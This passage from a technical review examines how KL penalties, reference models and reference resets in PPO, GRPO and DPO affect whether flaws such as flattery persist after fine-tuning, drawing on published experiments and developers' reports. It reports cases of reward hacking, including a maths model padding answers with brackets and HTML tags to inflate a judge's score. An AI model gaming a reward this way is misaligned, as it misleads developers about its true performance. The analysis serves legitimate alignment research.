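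Across 20 random seeds, aligning the broad model first gave higher rewards and more output near the target in nearly every setting, whether training used PPO, GRPO or DPO. With PPO at β of 0.5 or below, the narrow model often stopped improving early, and longer training did not help. At β of 1 or above, the narrow model sometimes covered more of the true distribution than the broad model did, but produced far less of the target.

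It is unclear how severe the distillation was, because it raises each cluster's weight to a power that a figure caption gives as 10 and the appendix gives as 1.25. A cluster that started with half the weight of another would end up with about a thousandth of the other's weight at a power of 10, but 42% of it at 1.25.

Cha and Cho repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model served as the ground truth. A 360-million-parameter model trained on its text was the broad reference, and a 135-million-parameter model distilled from that one was the narrow reference. All responses continued the word "The", and β was 0.7. Over three seeds, aligning before distillation again gave higher reward and more text of the target kind, with both PPO and DPO. With DPO, distilling first kept slightly better coverage.

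The language-model experiment is a poor test of the argument about rare behaviour. The reward came from another distilled model, trained on text sampled at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. High reward therefore went to text that already had high probability under the broad model.

In both tests, the starting model and the reference model also change together, and in the second the aligned models differ in size. The odds rule suggests that the starting model may matter more than Cha and Cho allow. They describe the penalty as becoming infinite when the reference gives a good response zero probability, but acknowledge that real probabilities are seldom exactly zero. Above zero, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. Suppose the reference model is honest once in a million responses, and honesty earns one more unit of reward than flattery.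 The best policy is honest 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. But a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model needs about a million samples to produce one honest response, whatever β is.

Two more runs would separate the causes, one with a narrow starting model and a broad reference, and one with the two exchanged.

### Whether a poor reference starves DPO of gradient

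Cha and Cho also argue that DPO barely learns from a pair if the reference model gives the preferred response a very low probability. Let L be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model finds the rejected response, and let m be the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy finds the preferred one. DPO's update for the pair is proportional to β times a weight:

weight = σ(−β(m + L))

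At the start of ordinary DPO, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so m = −L and the weight is exactly 0.5 for every pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in *Pre-DPO*. A large L therefore doesn't make the gradient vanish at that point. Cha and Cho get a vanishing weight at large L because they set m to about zero.

The weight shrinks as the policy learns. By the time the policy finds the two responses equally likely, m is zero and the weight has fallen to 1/(1 + exp(βL)):

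| Reference model's preference for the rejected response | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times likelier (L = 6.9) | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| L = 50 | 0.38 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

The effect is strong only when β times L is large. An L of 50 is plausible for responses of several hundred tokens because small differences per token add up. At the β of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used for SmolLM2, learning can fade long before the policy reverses a ranking with an L that large.

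Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 64,000 preference pairs. Before training, the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of test pairs. DPO raised this to only 49.5% at β = 0.1, but to 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.01 to 0.005 also lowered the model's score on a test of instruction-following from 16.25 to 12.36. At common settings, then, DPO leaves many of the reference model's wrong rankings in place, and lowering β enough to reverse most of them may reduce quality.

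### Stronger references in DPO

The same study kept the starting model and preference data fixed and changed only the reference model, choosing the best β for each. Scores are length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with one of its own.

| Reference model | Starting from Mistral-7B | Best β | Starting from Tulu-2-7B | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
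| No DPO training | 7.57 | – | 8.50 | – |
| Copy of the starting model | 16.25 | 0.01 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 1 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 0.01 | 11.17 | 1 |
| Copy already trained with DPO | 16.75 | 1 | – | – |
| Copy that does not see the instruction | 13.63 | 0.01 | – | – |

Mistral-7B gained four points when the reference was a stronger model from its own family. With that same reference, Tulu-2-7B ended up worse than it was before training, and its output degenerated at β of 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained. This is consistent with Tulu-2-7B, which is based on Llama 2, doing better with a Llama 3 reference, but only a handful of pairings were tested, too few to establish a rule.

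The best β rose from 0.01 to 1 when Mistral-7B was trained with the stronger Mistral model as its reference. A strong KL penalty helps when the reference is better than the policy. But the trained model scored 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55, so much of the improvement may come from imitating the reference rather than from learning more from the preference pairs.

These experiments used models that are now old, and later work has explained part of the result. Pan and colleagues show that using a reference different from the starting model changes how heavily DPO weights each preference pair from the first step. When the starting model is the reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With a different reference and β = 0.1, a pair's weight starts at 0.88 if the reference favours the preferred response by 20 nats more than the policy does, and at 0.12 if it favours that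 response by 20 nats less.

One method trains a model once, then returns to the original starting point and trains again on the same data, with the model from the first run as reference. On models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this added an average of 2.5 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. A similar experiment by Liu and colleagues produced a gain of half a point, which is too small to mean much on about 800 test prompts.

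Such a reference has already moved in the direction of the preference data, which matters to a developer trying to remove a flaw. If annotators liked flattery, the reference has moved towards flattery too. General quality scores cannot show whether that happened, and neither study measured a specific unwanted behaviour.

### Several references and averaged references

A developer with two imperfect models could penalise departure from both. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what this does. With weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1, the sum of the two reverse-KL terms is

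α₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + α₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) = KL(π ‖ π_G) − ln F

where π_G(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ / F, and F makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since F does not depend on the policy, two penalties have the same effect as one penalty towards π_G, the weighted geometric mean of the references. With forward KL, the equivalent single reference is the ordinary weighted average, α₁π₁ + α₂π₂.

The difference matters when only one reference has the flaw. Suppose a single token decides whether a response flatters, and two equally weighted references flatter 20% and 0.1% of the time. Their geometric mean flatters 1.6% of the time, and their ordinary average about 10%. Under reverse KL, which corresponds to the geometric mean, a response needs support from both references, so one clean model can suppress much of the other's flaw. A useful behaviour that only one of them has can be suppressed in the same way.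 GRPO's usual k3 penalty acts like forward KL at each token, so adding a clean reference with equal weight would only about halve the flaw.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, average the models' weights instead of their output probabilities. They trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds, started PPO from one of them, and used the average of the two as the reference. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the results with ordinary PPO. These are the win rates, with a tie counting as half a win:

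| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

PPO with the averaged reference beat ordinary PPO in all nine comparisons, though some of the margins could be due to chance. For Llama2-7B on Arena-Hard, it had 102 wins and 62 losses, with the rest tied, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Its margin on UltraFeedback, 477 wins to 447 losses, easily could be. Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline, since on Arena-Hard it barely beat the Llama2-7B model it started from (58 wins and 52 losses).

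When Chegini and colleagues used the other SFT model alone as the reference for Mistral-7B, the win rate against ordinary PPO on Arena-Hard fell to 43%, even after they retuned β. The two SFT models differed only in their random seeds, so the problem was probably the distance between the starting model and the reference. Separate KL penalties towards the two models, which amount to a single penalty towards their geometric mean, did no better than ordinary PPO.

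Two such models learned from the same examples, so averaging them would probably not remove a flaw that came from those examples, such as flattery. Averaging would help more with a flaw that came from data only one of the models had seen.

### A weak reference for an image model

In image generation, the same weights can serve as a weak or a strong reference, depending on whether they are run with guidance. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps. Most users run it with classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to work without guidance, which takes less compute. The pretrained model without guidance would be the natural reference, but its images are much worse than those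 made with guidance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that a strong penalty towards this reference can pull the policy towards low-quality images and cancel what the reward teaches.

One experiment used the guided version of the pretrained image model as the reference, in place of the unguided version. This is similar to using a language model with a corrective prompt as the reference, since the reference has learned the same things as the starting model but runs differently. Even with no reward, the penalty would teach the policy to imitate guided images.

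Their full method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score for following complex prompts from 0.63 to 0.93. An automatic rating of visual appeal rose slightly, from 5.39 to 5.44, while every competing method in the comparison lowered it. Training the model to render text instead reduced the rating to 5.33. The method also introduced a new loss and varied the penalty's strength with the reward, so it is unclear from these scores how much the change of reference contributed.

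*FewStepRL* (2026), which trains faster image models, offers one penalty towards the model before RL and another towards the teacher model. The teacher predicts a different quantity from the policy, so the code has to convert its predictions before comparing them. Similarly, a token-level KL penalty for language models requires both models to have the same vocabulary. DPO doesn't require this because it compares whole responses, and Llama 3 worked as the reference for Tulu 2 even though the two models split text into tokens differently.

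### Testing a cleaner reference

A direct test would start two runs from the same model, with the same reward and β, but use reference models that differ only in one flaw. The comparison by Liu and colleagues had this design, but its references differed in general ability. The flaw should not affect the reward. For example, if flattery lowers the reward by 1 and β is 0.1, the odds rule predicts almost no flattery with either reference, so the two runs would look alike.

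The developer also has to find a reference that lacks the flaw but otherwise resembles the starting model. If the only difference is that the reference flatters 1% of the time instead of 20%, the KL divergence at the first step is 0.43 nats. But two separately trained models also differ in wording and format. If those differences add 0.05 nats per token, they total 50 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is a penalty of 5 units of reward at β = 0.1. That would outweigh a reward gap of 1, and the penalty would mostly push the model to copy the reference's style.

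Chegini and colleagues ran into an extreme version of this problem when a high β, combined with their averaged reference, drove response length towards zero. They explain that an empty response has no KL divergence, presumably because their code did not count the token that ends the response. Even if the code counted it, stopping at once could still lower the penalty. If the reference model stops immediately once in a million times, an empty response has a log-ratio of at most 13.8 nats, compared with 50 for the full-length response above. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, full-length responses have no penalty at first, so this incentive is absent.

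Lowering β reduces the pressure to copy style but slows the removal of the flaw. By the formula from Che and colleagues, a reference that flatters 1% of the time pulls down a trained model's 20% flattery rate with a force of 3.2β if flattery does not affect the reward. At β = 0.001, that is about 300 times weaker than a reward gap of 1. Training with a clean reference could thus have the right optimum and still reduce flattery little in a run of ordinary length. The PACT experiments suggest applying a stronger penalty only to the tokens relevant to the flaw, which would avoid much of the pressure to copy style.

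The reference also has to be free of the unwanted behaviour beyond the developer's tests. If 1,000 test responses contain no flattery, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). With a reward that favours flattery by one unit and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise that rate to 98.5%. If the reference flatters on prompts outside the tests, the penalty can also preserve flattery there.

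## Experiments that reset or move the reference during training

A developer without a clean reference model may be able to make one, because the policy can lose flaws as it trains. Several methods therefore update the reference during training. A hard reset copies the policy's current weights into the reference model, at fixed intervals or when progress stalls. A soft update repeatedly moves the reference part of the way towards the policy, making it a moving average of past policies.

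*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) describes an older method that resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and then sets the average back to the initial model. The paper reports higher reward with less drift from the initial model on tasks that include translation and a technical question-answering chatbot. Drift can remove flaws as well as skills, so these results do not show what happened to any unwanted behaviour. Each reset brings the policy back towards the initial model, so the method probably tends to preserve old flaws.

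### How several rounds add up

Suppose training reaches its optimum before each hard reset. In the first round the reference is the original model, and the best policy is

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This policy then becomes the reference for the second round:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

After i rounds the exponent is i · r(y)/β, which equals r(y)/(β/i). So i rounds at strength β have the same optimum as a single round at strength β/i (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

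In terms of the odds rule, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(−Δ/β) again. For a reference model that flatters 20% of the time, with β = 1, the rates are:

| Rounds completed | Flattery lowers the reward by 1 | Flattery does not affect the reward | Flattery raises the reward by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 20% | 83% |
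| 5 | 0.17% | 20% | 97% |

Resetting the reference helps remove an existing flaw only if the reward discourages it. If the reward mistakenly favours flattery, each reset makes the increased rate of flattery the new baseline.

Resetting the reference after each round also makes the effects of a faulty reward persist after the reward is corrected. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains image-reading models in stages and resets the reference after each one. It gives a version of the formula for rewards that change between stages, in which the final policy depends on the sum of all the stages' rewards. Suppose developers discover after five rounds that their reward has favoured flattery, and correct it so that flattery loses 1 unit instead. With the latest policy as the reference, the next round lowers flattery only from 97% to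 93%, and it takes five corrected rounds to return to 20%. With the original model as the reference, a single round would lower it to 8.4%.

The logged KL divergence can hide such a change. On the way from 20% to 97%, no single round moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats from its current reference, but the divergence from the original model reaches 1.45 nats. Developers who use resets need to keep the original model if they want to measure the total divergence.

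In practice, a round may end before it converges, and it then contributes less than the formula predicts. The timing of resets also changes how much the penalty restrains the policy. If the code reset the reference after every update, the policy and the reference would be identical each time it calculated the penalty, so the KL gradient would be zero and the run would behave as if it had no penalty.

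### Summarisation with a known true reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested hard resets on a task in which models summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, the stand-in for human judgement. They trained other reward models to predict its preferences, and GRPO used only those, so the policy could exploit their errors. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a model's summary to the one supplied with the dataset:

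| Model | SFT only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved GRPO considerably on three of the four models but did not improve it on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Pythia 1B with resets beat the larger Pythia 2.8B without them. The gold score shows whether higher training reward meant better summaries, so it captures reward hacking in general, but it does not measure how often any particular unwanted behaviour occurred before or after training.

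Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty, which a smaller β would also do. On Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the runs with resets. Neither did the stepped schedule mentioned earlier, which kept the original reference and used a strength of β/i in round i. Another comparison was between a run with β = 0.3 and resets and a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. By the formula, these have the same optimum after five rounds. Their training rewards were similar around that point, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

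Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the optimum that training finds. An optimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that, at a sharp optimum, a reward model may give very different scores to two similar responses. If the true quality of similar responses differs only slightly, at least one of those scores must be wrong. Such errors should be less common at a flat optimum.

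Their measurements on Pythia 1B fit the argument. At the start of each round, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better. Resetting the reference then keeps the policy near this flatter region, which changing β does not do. This would also explain why longer rounds generally worked better, and why a reset as soon as the reward stalls might come too early.

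The theory does not quite cover language models. It assumes that the policy chooses a point in a continuous space, with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. It also covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks in the reward.

The KL estimator could also be part of the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate in the TRL library. If that estimate is k3, the penalty acts like forward KL at each token, and the β/i equivalence no longer holds. In the one-token flattery example with β = 1, each round under forward KL replaces the honest share of responses with its square root. After five rounds, 0.7% of responses flatter, compared with 3.4% after one round at β = 0.2. If the reward favours flattery, the figures are 95% and 85%. With k3, resets would therefore strengthen the reward's effect more than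 the β/i schedule does, whether the reward is right or wrong. This might explain part of the gap between resets and the schedule, but not why every fixed β failed.

### A second task, and penalising the gradient

The advantage of resets did not carry over to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Here GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method and stopped runs early:

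| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole pipeline was repeated with new SFT and reward models. Resets beat the plain KL penalty in only one of the three pipelines, the one with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. In the other two they did slightly worse. Three pipelines are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is what one would expect if resets amplify whatever the reward model scores highly.

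Gradient regularisation, the proposed alternative, uses no reference model. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective, which steers training towards flat optima. To estimate this term, the code calculates the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. Both calculations use the same sampled responses, so the extra computation is small compared with generating them.

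In one experiment with gradient regularisation, a small Qwen model learned grade-school maths from the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Without either gradient regularisation or a KL penalty, the model began to fill its answers with brackets and new HTML tags, which wrongly raised the judge's scores. Its true accuracy ended at 20.7%, compared with 24.2% under a KL penalty and 41.0% under gradient regularisation. For a larger policy, the three figures were 1.9%, 55.5% and 67.8%. The KL penalty used a single value of β, not tuned for the task. The results are evidence that flat optima can limit new reward hacking, but they provide little evidence about resets because the runs did not include any.

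Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour a wrong answer in a flat region of the reward. Flattery might be such a case. If a reward model scores flattery highly in almost any wording, small changes to the policy barely alter the score, so there is no large gradient to reveal the problem. Without a reference model, the method does not pull the policy back towards old flaws, but it also creates no incentive to remove a flaw that does not affect the reward.

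### Resets in long reasoning runs

In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA used resets to prolong training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO in eight successive runs, on maths, code, science and logic puzzles, and later also on instruction following. The KL coefficient β was only 0.0001. When validation scores dropped or stopped improving, they sometimes copied the policy into the reference and reset the optimiser, clearing the information it had stored from past gradients.

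Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in performance on competition programming problems. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. The final model beat the starting one by 14.7% on maths and 13.9% on coding. Each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, and later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples, so it is unclear how much the new reference contributed.

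The team says it resets the reference because the KL term can come to dominate the loss. That is surprising at such a small β, but the k3 estimator could cause it. If the policy has lowered a token's probability from the reference's 50% to 0.0005%, the ratio r between the two is 100,000, and sampling that token once adds a penalty of about 10. The policy would rarely sample such a token, but it could still appear because each step covers thousands of long responses.

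*Scaling Up RL* evaluates task performance, but it also mentions two unwanted behaviours during training. The starting model put its final answers to logic puzzles in the wrong format, so it failed even easy algebra and arithmetic. After training it scored well on these, so the habit must have largely disappeared. The resets' contribution is unclear, because the grader gave no credit for the wrong format and there was no run without resets for comparison. The second behaviour emerged in the third run, when the model started repeating its answers and failing to stop. The team responded by penalising unfinished responses in the reward. A reset at that point, without the change to the reward, would have put the repetition into the reference.

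*ARMOR* offers some evidence on how much the choice of checkpoint matters, though it doesn't use the reference model for a KL penalty. Instead, it adds one correct response from the reference model to each group during training. Runs that reset the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps reached higher maths accuracy than a run that never reset it. Another run started from a checkpoint whose accuracy had already fallen. It recovered, but its peak accuracy was clearly lower than that of a run started from the best checkpoint. Both the starting policy and the reference were worse in that run, so either could explain the lower peak.

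Returning to an older reference can also do harm. When the same team continued training from its best checkpoint with an ordinary KL penalty toward the base model, performance fell quickly. *ARMOR* measured accuracy on reasoning and general-knowledge tests and did not track any specific unwanted behaviour.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, did measure a behaviour they wanted to reduce, needlessly long reasoning. They reduced the reward for a correct answer by a small factor for every reasoning token. A KL penalty kept the model from changing too fast and forgetting how to reason, and periodic resets let its response length keep moving away from the original. On grade-school maths, responses were 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B than after training without the discount, at nearly the same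 accuracy. The reward opposed the behaviour, so this is the favourable case in the table of rounds. However, both kinds of run used the same reset schedule, so the comparison shows the effect of the discount and not of the resets.

Language mixing is a similar case. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually moves a model's reasoning into a target language, and adds resets and a KL penalty late in training. Performance dropped substantially when both were removed together, so the effect of each alone is unclear from this result. The paper also describes an earlier model, M-Thinker, that answered a Thai maths question in a mixture of English and Chinese, which a language detector rated as almost certainly Thai. If a reward relied on that detector, a reset would make the mixture part of the reference, and the next round of training would start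 from a model that already mixes languages.

### Resets in DPO

In DPO, a reset also restores the weight on each preference pair, which shrinks as the policy learns. In the earlier example, where the rejected response is 50 nats more likely than the chosen one under the reference and β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy. A reset returns it to 0.5. If the reference is reset each time the policy has moved by 10 nats, the weight never falls below 0.27. Resets therefore make it easier to overturn the original reference's ranking of two responses, even when the annotators' label is wrong.

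Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) give a related motive for trust-region DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, which leaves more probability for text unlike anything in the data. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck this way because the curvature of the loss vanishes as the policy moves away from the reference, and that resetting the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO made out-of-data sequences more likely, while hard and soft updates to the reference both made them less likely.

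For the Pythia models, the preferred settings were a hard reset every 512 steps or a soft update that gave the current policy a weight of 0.6 at every step. For Llama 3 8B, they were 32 steps and a weight of 0.8. With a weight of 0.6, each soft update keeps 40% of the old reference, so after five steps the original model contributes about 1% of the weights.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 8B model rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard resets. The 18.2% figure came from another paper with the same set-up. Results on the older Pythia models were less consistent. With GPT-4 as the judge, soft updates beat ordinary DPO by 42.4% to 32.4% on dialogues with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but lost by 40.6% to 35.0% with the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets made little difference to DPO on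 their summarisation task. They suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks that the policy could exploit.

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closer than most to measuring unwanted behaviour. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including harmlessness, and the versions with the favoured settings beat DPO. Their average score across the qualities was also higher at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and lowering β in ordinary DPO did not achieve this. These results don't show how much unwanted behaviour persisted, because they compare two trained models and because an average rating can improve without much change in how often a model does something harmful.

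### A reference that never stops moving

Zhang and Ba use a much slower moving average with GRPO. They recommend updating the reference every 10 steps and keeping 99% of the old reference each time. At that rate, the reference takes about 690 steps to move halfway to a fixed policy.

Zhang and Ba replaced the fixed reference with a moving average, which raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9%. They credit this second gain to the moving average in one passage and to its combination with a new KL estimator in another. They also needed a small KL penalty to prevent training from collapsing when they updated all the weights. They measured only task accuracy.

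Their analysis of the training dynamics is more informative about persistence. It treats the reward gradient as constant for a while and follows the gap between the policy's weights and the reference's. Once that gap settles, their equations imply that the policy moves at this fraction of the speed it would have without a penalty:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

Here η is the share of the old reference kept at each update, α is the learning rate, and λ measures how strongly changing the weights in that direction affects the model's output. For simplicity, the formula assumes an update at every step. If η is 0.99 and αβλ is 0.01, the policy moves at half speed. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the penalty eventually stops the policy from moving.

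A moving-average reference limits how fast behaviour changes, but not how far it eventually changes. Suppose flattery raises the reward by 1, β = 1, and the reference model initially flatters 20% of the time. With a fixed reference, flattery stops increasing at 40%. With a moving average, it keeps rising towards 100%, though the slower change gives a developer more time to notice it.

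## What developers' training reports show

Most developers who described their training in 2025 and 2026 had dropped the KL penalty, at least from RL on reasoning. ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of *DAPO* (2025). Xiaomi did the same in *MiMo* (2025), Zhipu AI in *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), and the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3* (2025). Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model, although the earlier Kimi k1.5 had a penalty. DeepSeek kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-R1* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), then replaced one of its RL stages in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

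| Report | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | β = 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | None | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start anyway |
| *MiMo* | None | Frees the policy without harming stability |
| *GLM-4.5* | None in reasoning RL | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept, with a corrected estimator and a strength that varies by domain | Stable training; weak or no penalty can help in maths |
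| *Olmo 3* | None | Less restricted updates, with no over-optimisation or instability |
| *GLM-5* | None in reasoning RL | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | None, and no reference model | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Specialist models use settings close to earlier work; distillation then replaces mixed RL | Avoids losses that come with mixed RL |

*GLM-5* also lists a setting called β, with a value of 2. It makes training ignore a token if the probabilities computed for it by the sampling software and the training software differ by more than a factor of two, so it is not a penalty strength.

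### How DeepSeek kept the penalty

The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by RL directly from a base model, trained for 10,400 steps with β at 0.001. The team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or 25 times before training ended. If each of the 26 stretches had reached its optimum under an exact reverse-KL penalty, the final policy would have matched the optimum of a single run with β at about 0.00004. The penalty may have slowed the model's movement, but it can have done little to limit how far the model eventually moved from the base model. NVIDIA's long reasoning runs combined an even smaller β with occasional resets of the reference model.

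DeepSeek and *DAPO* both observe that training on long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point. DeepSeek therefore updates the reference model, while *DAPO* concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary. Their shared observation shows that a fixed reference would hold the policy back, but not whether the behaviour it would preserve is worth keeping.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the k3 estimator by multiplying it by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The correction is meant to keep training stable, because plain k3 gives very large weights to tokens the current policy has become very unlikely to produce, which makes updates noisy and degrades the model's output.

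A behaviour that training has almost removed consists of such tokens, so the correction should also affect persistence. In the earlier one-token example, plain k3 left far more flattery than the reverse-KL gradient did at the same small β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the example is closer to its method than to ordinary GRPO. DeepSeek did not present the correction as a way to remove flaws, and its discussion of the estimator includes no measurements of any flaw.

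### The case for dropping the penalty

A KL penalty is useful mainly when the reward might be wrong. If a program can check the answer, the reward is less likely to be wrong, and the penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that is assumed to be worse at the task. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its reasoning grew much longer.

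Even a small β can matter when responses are long. Suppose a policy differs from its reference by 0.05 nats per token. Over 32,768 tokens, the limit for most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, that adds up to about 1,600 nats. At β = 0.001, a penalty subtracted from the reward would then be about 1.6, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The DeepSeek team says it puts the penalty in the loss instead because penalizing the cumulative KL may discourage long responses. The argument therefore applies less to GRPO's usual penalty, which is computed token by token.

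The reference model also takes up memory and computing time. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of a 671-billion-parameter model such as DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.3 terabytes. DeepSeek's software loads the reference after the policy has generated its responses, runs it over them once and then moves it out of GPU memory. Large developers can meet these demands if they think it worthwhile. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek compared its model's output with that of more than ten teacher models, over the full vocabulary.

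There is less evidence about how much the penalty slows learning. Zhipu AI says it removed the penalty from *GLM-5* "to accelerate RL improvement", but gives no comparison. Lambert and his co-workers measured the trade-off in TMax, a recipe for command-line agents. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's limit on each update slows movement away from the initial model even without a KL penalty. In their runs, this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. The explicit penalty widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, so they left it out of their other RL experiments. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

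According to Lambert, recent work on agents focuses on keeping the policy close to the version that generated the samples. Agents may take dozens of turns, and the policy can change while a response is still being generated. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and did not appear below five. Developers now often discard tokens on which the sampling policy and the policy in training differ too much. Such methods limit how fast the policy changes but don't pull it back towards earlier behaviour, whether that is an old flaw or a good behaviour it has lost.

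### The case for keeping it

Many rewards are easier to exploit than a maths checker. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage, and uses a model to grade responses to general tasks. A developer using both kinds of reward can weaken the KL penalty where a program checks the answer and keep it where a model grades the response. DeepSeek does vary the penalty's strength by domain, but it gives only performance as the reason and doesn't mention how exploitable each reward is.

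In the second RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. That stage kept most of the settings of the first, in which the KL coefficient β was 0.001. The team evidently did not expect such a weak penalty to prevent reward hacking on its own.

A KL penalty also helps keep text readable, but it did not stop DeepSeek-R1-Zero from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. The team attributes the mixing to the base model having learned several languages, which would give the reference model some tendency to mix them too. Frequent resets of the reference model may also have helped preserve the mixing. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

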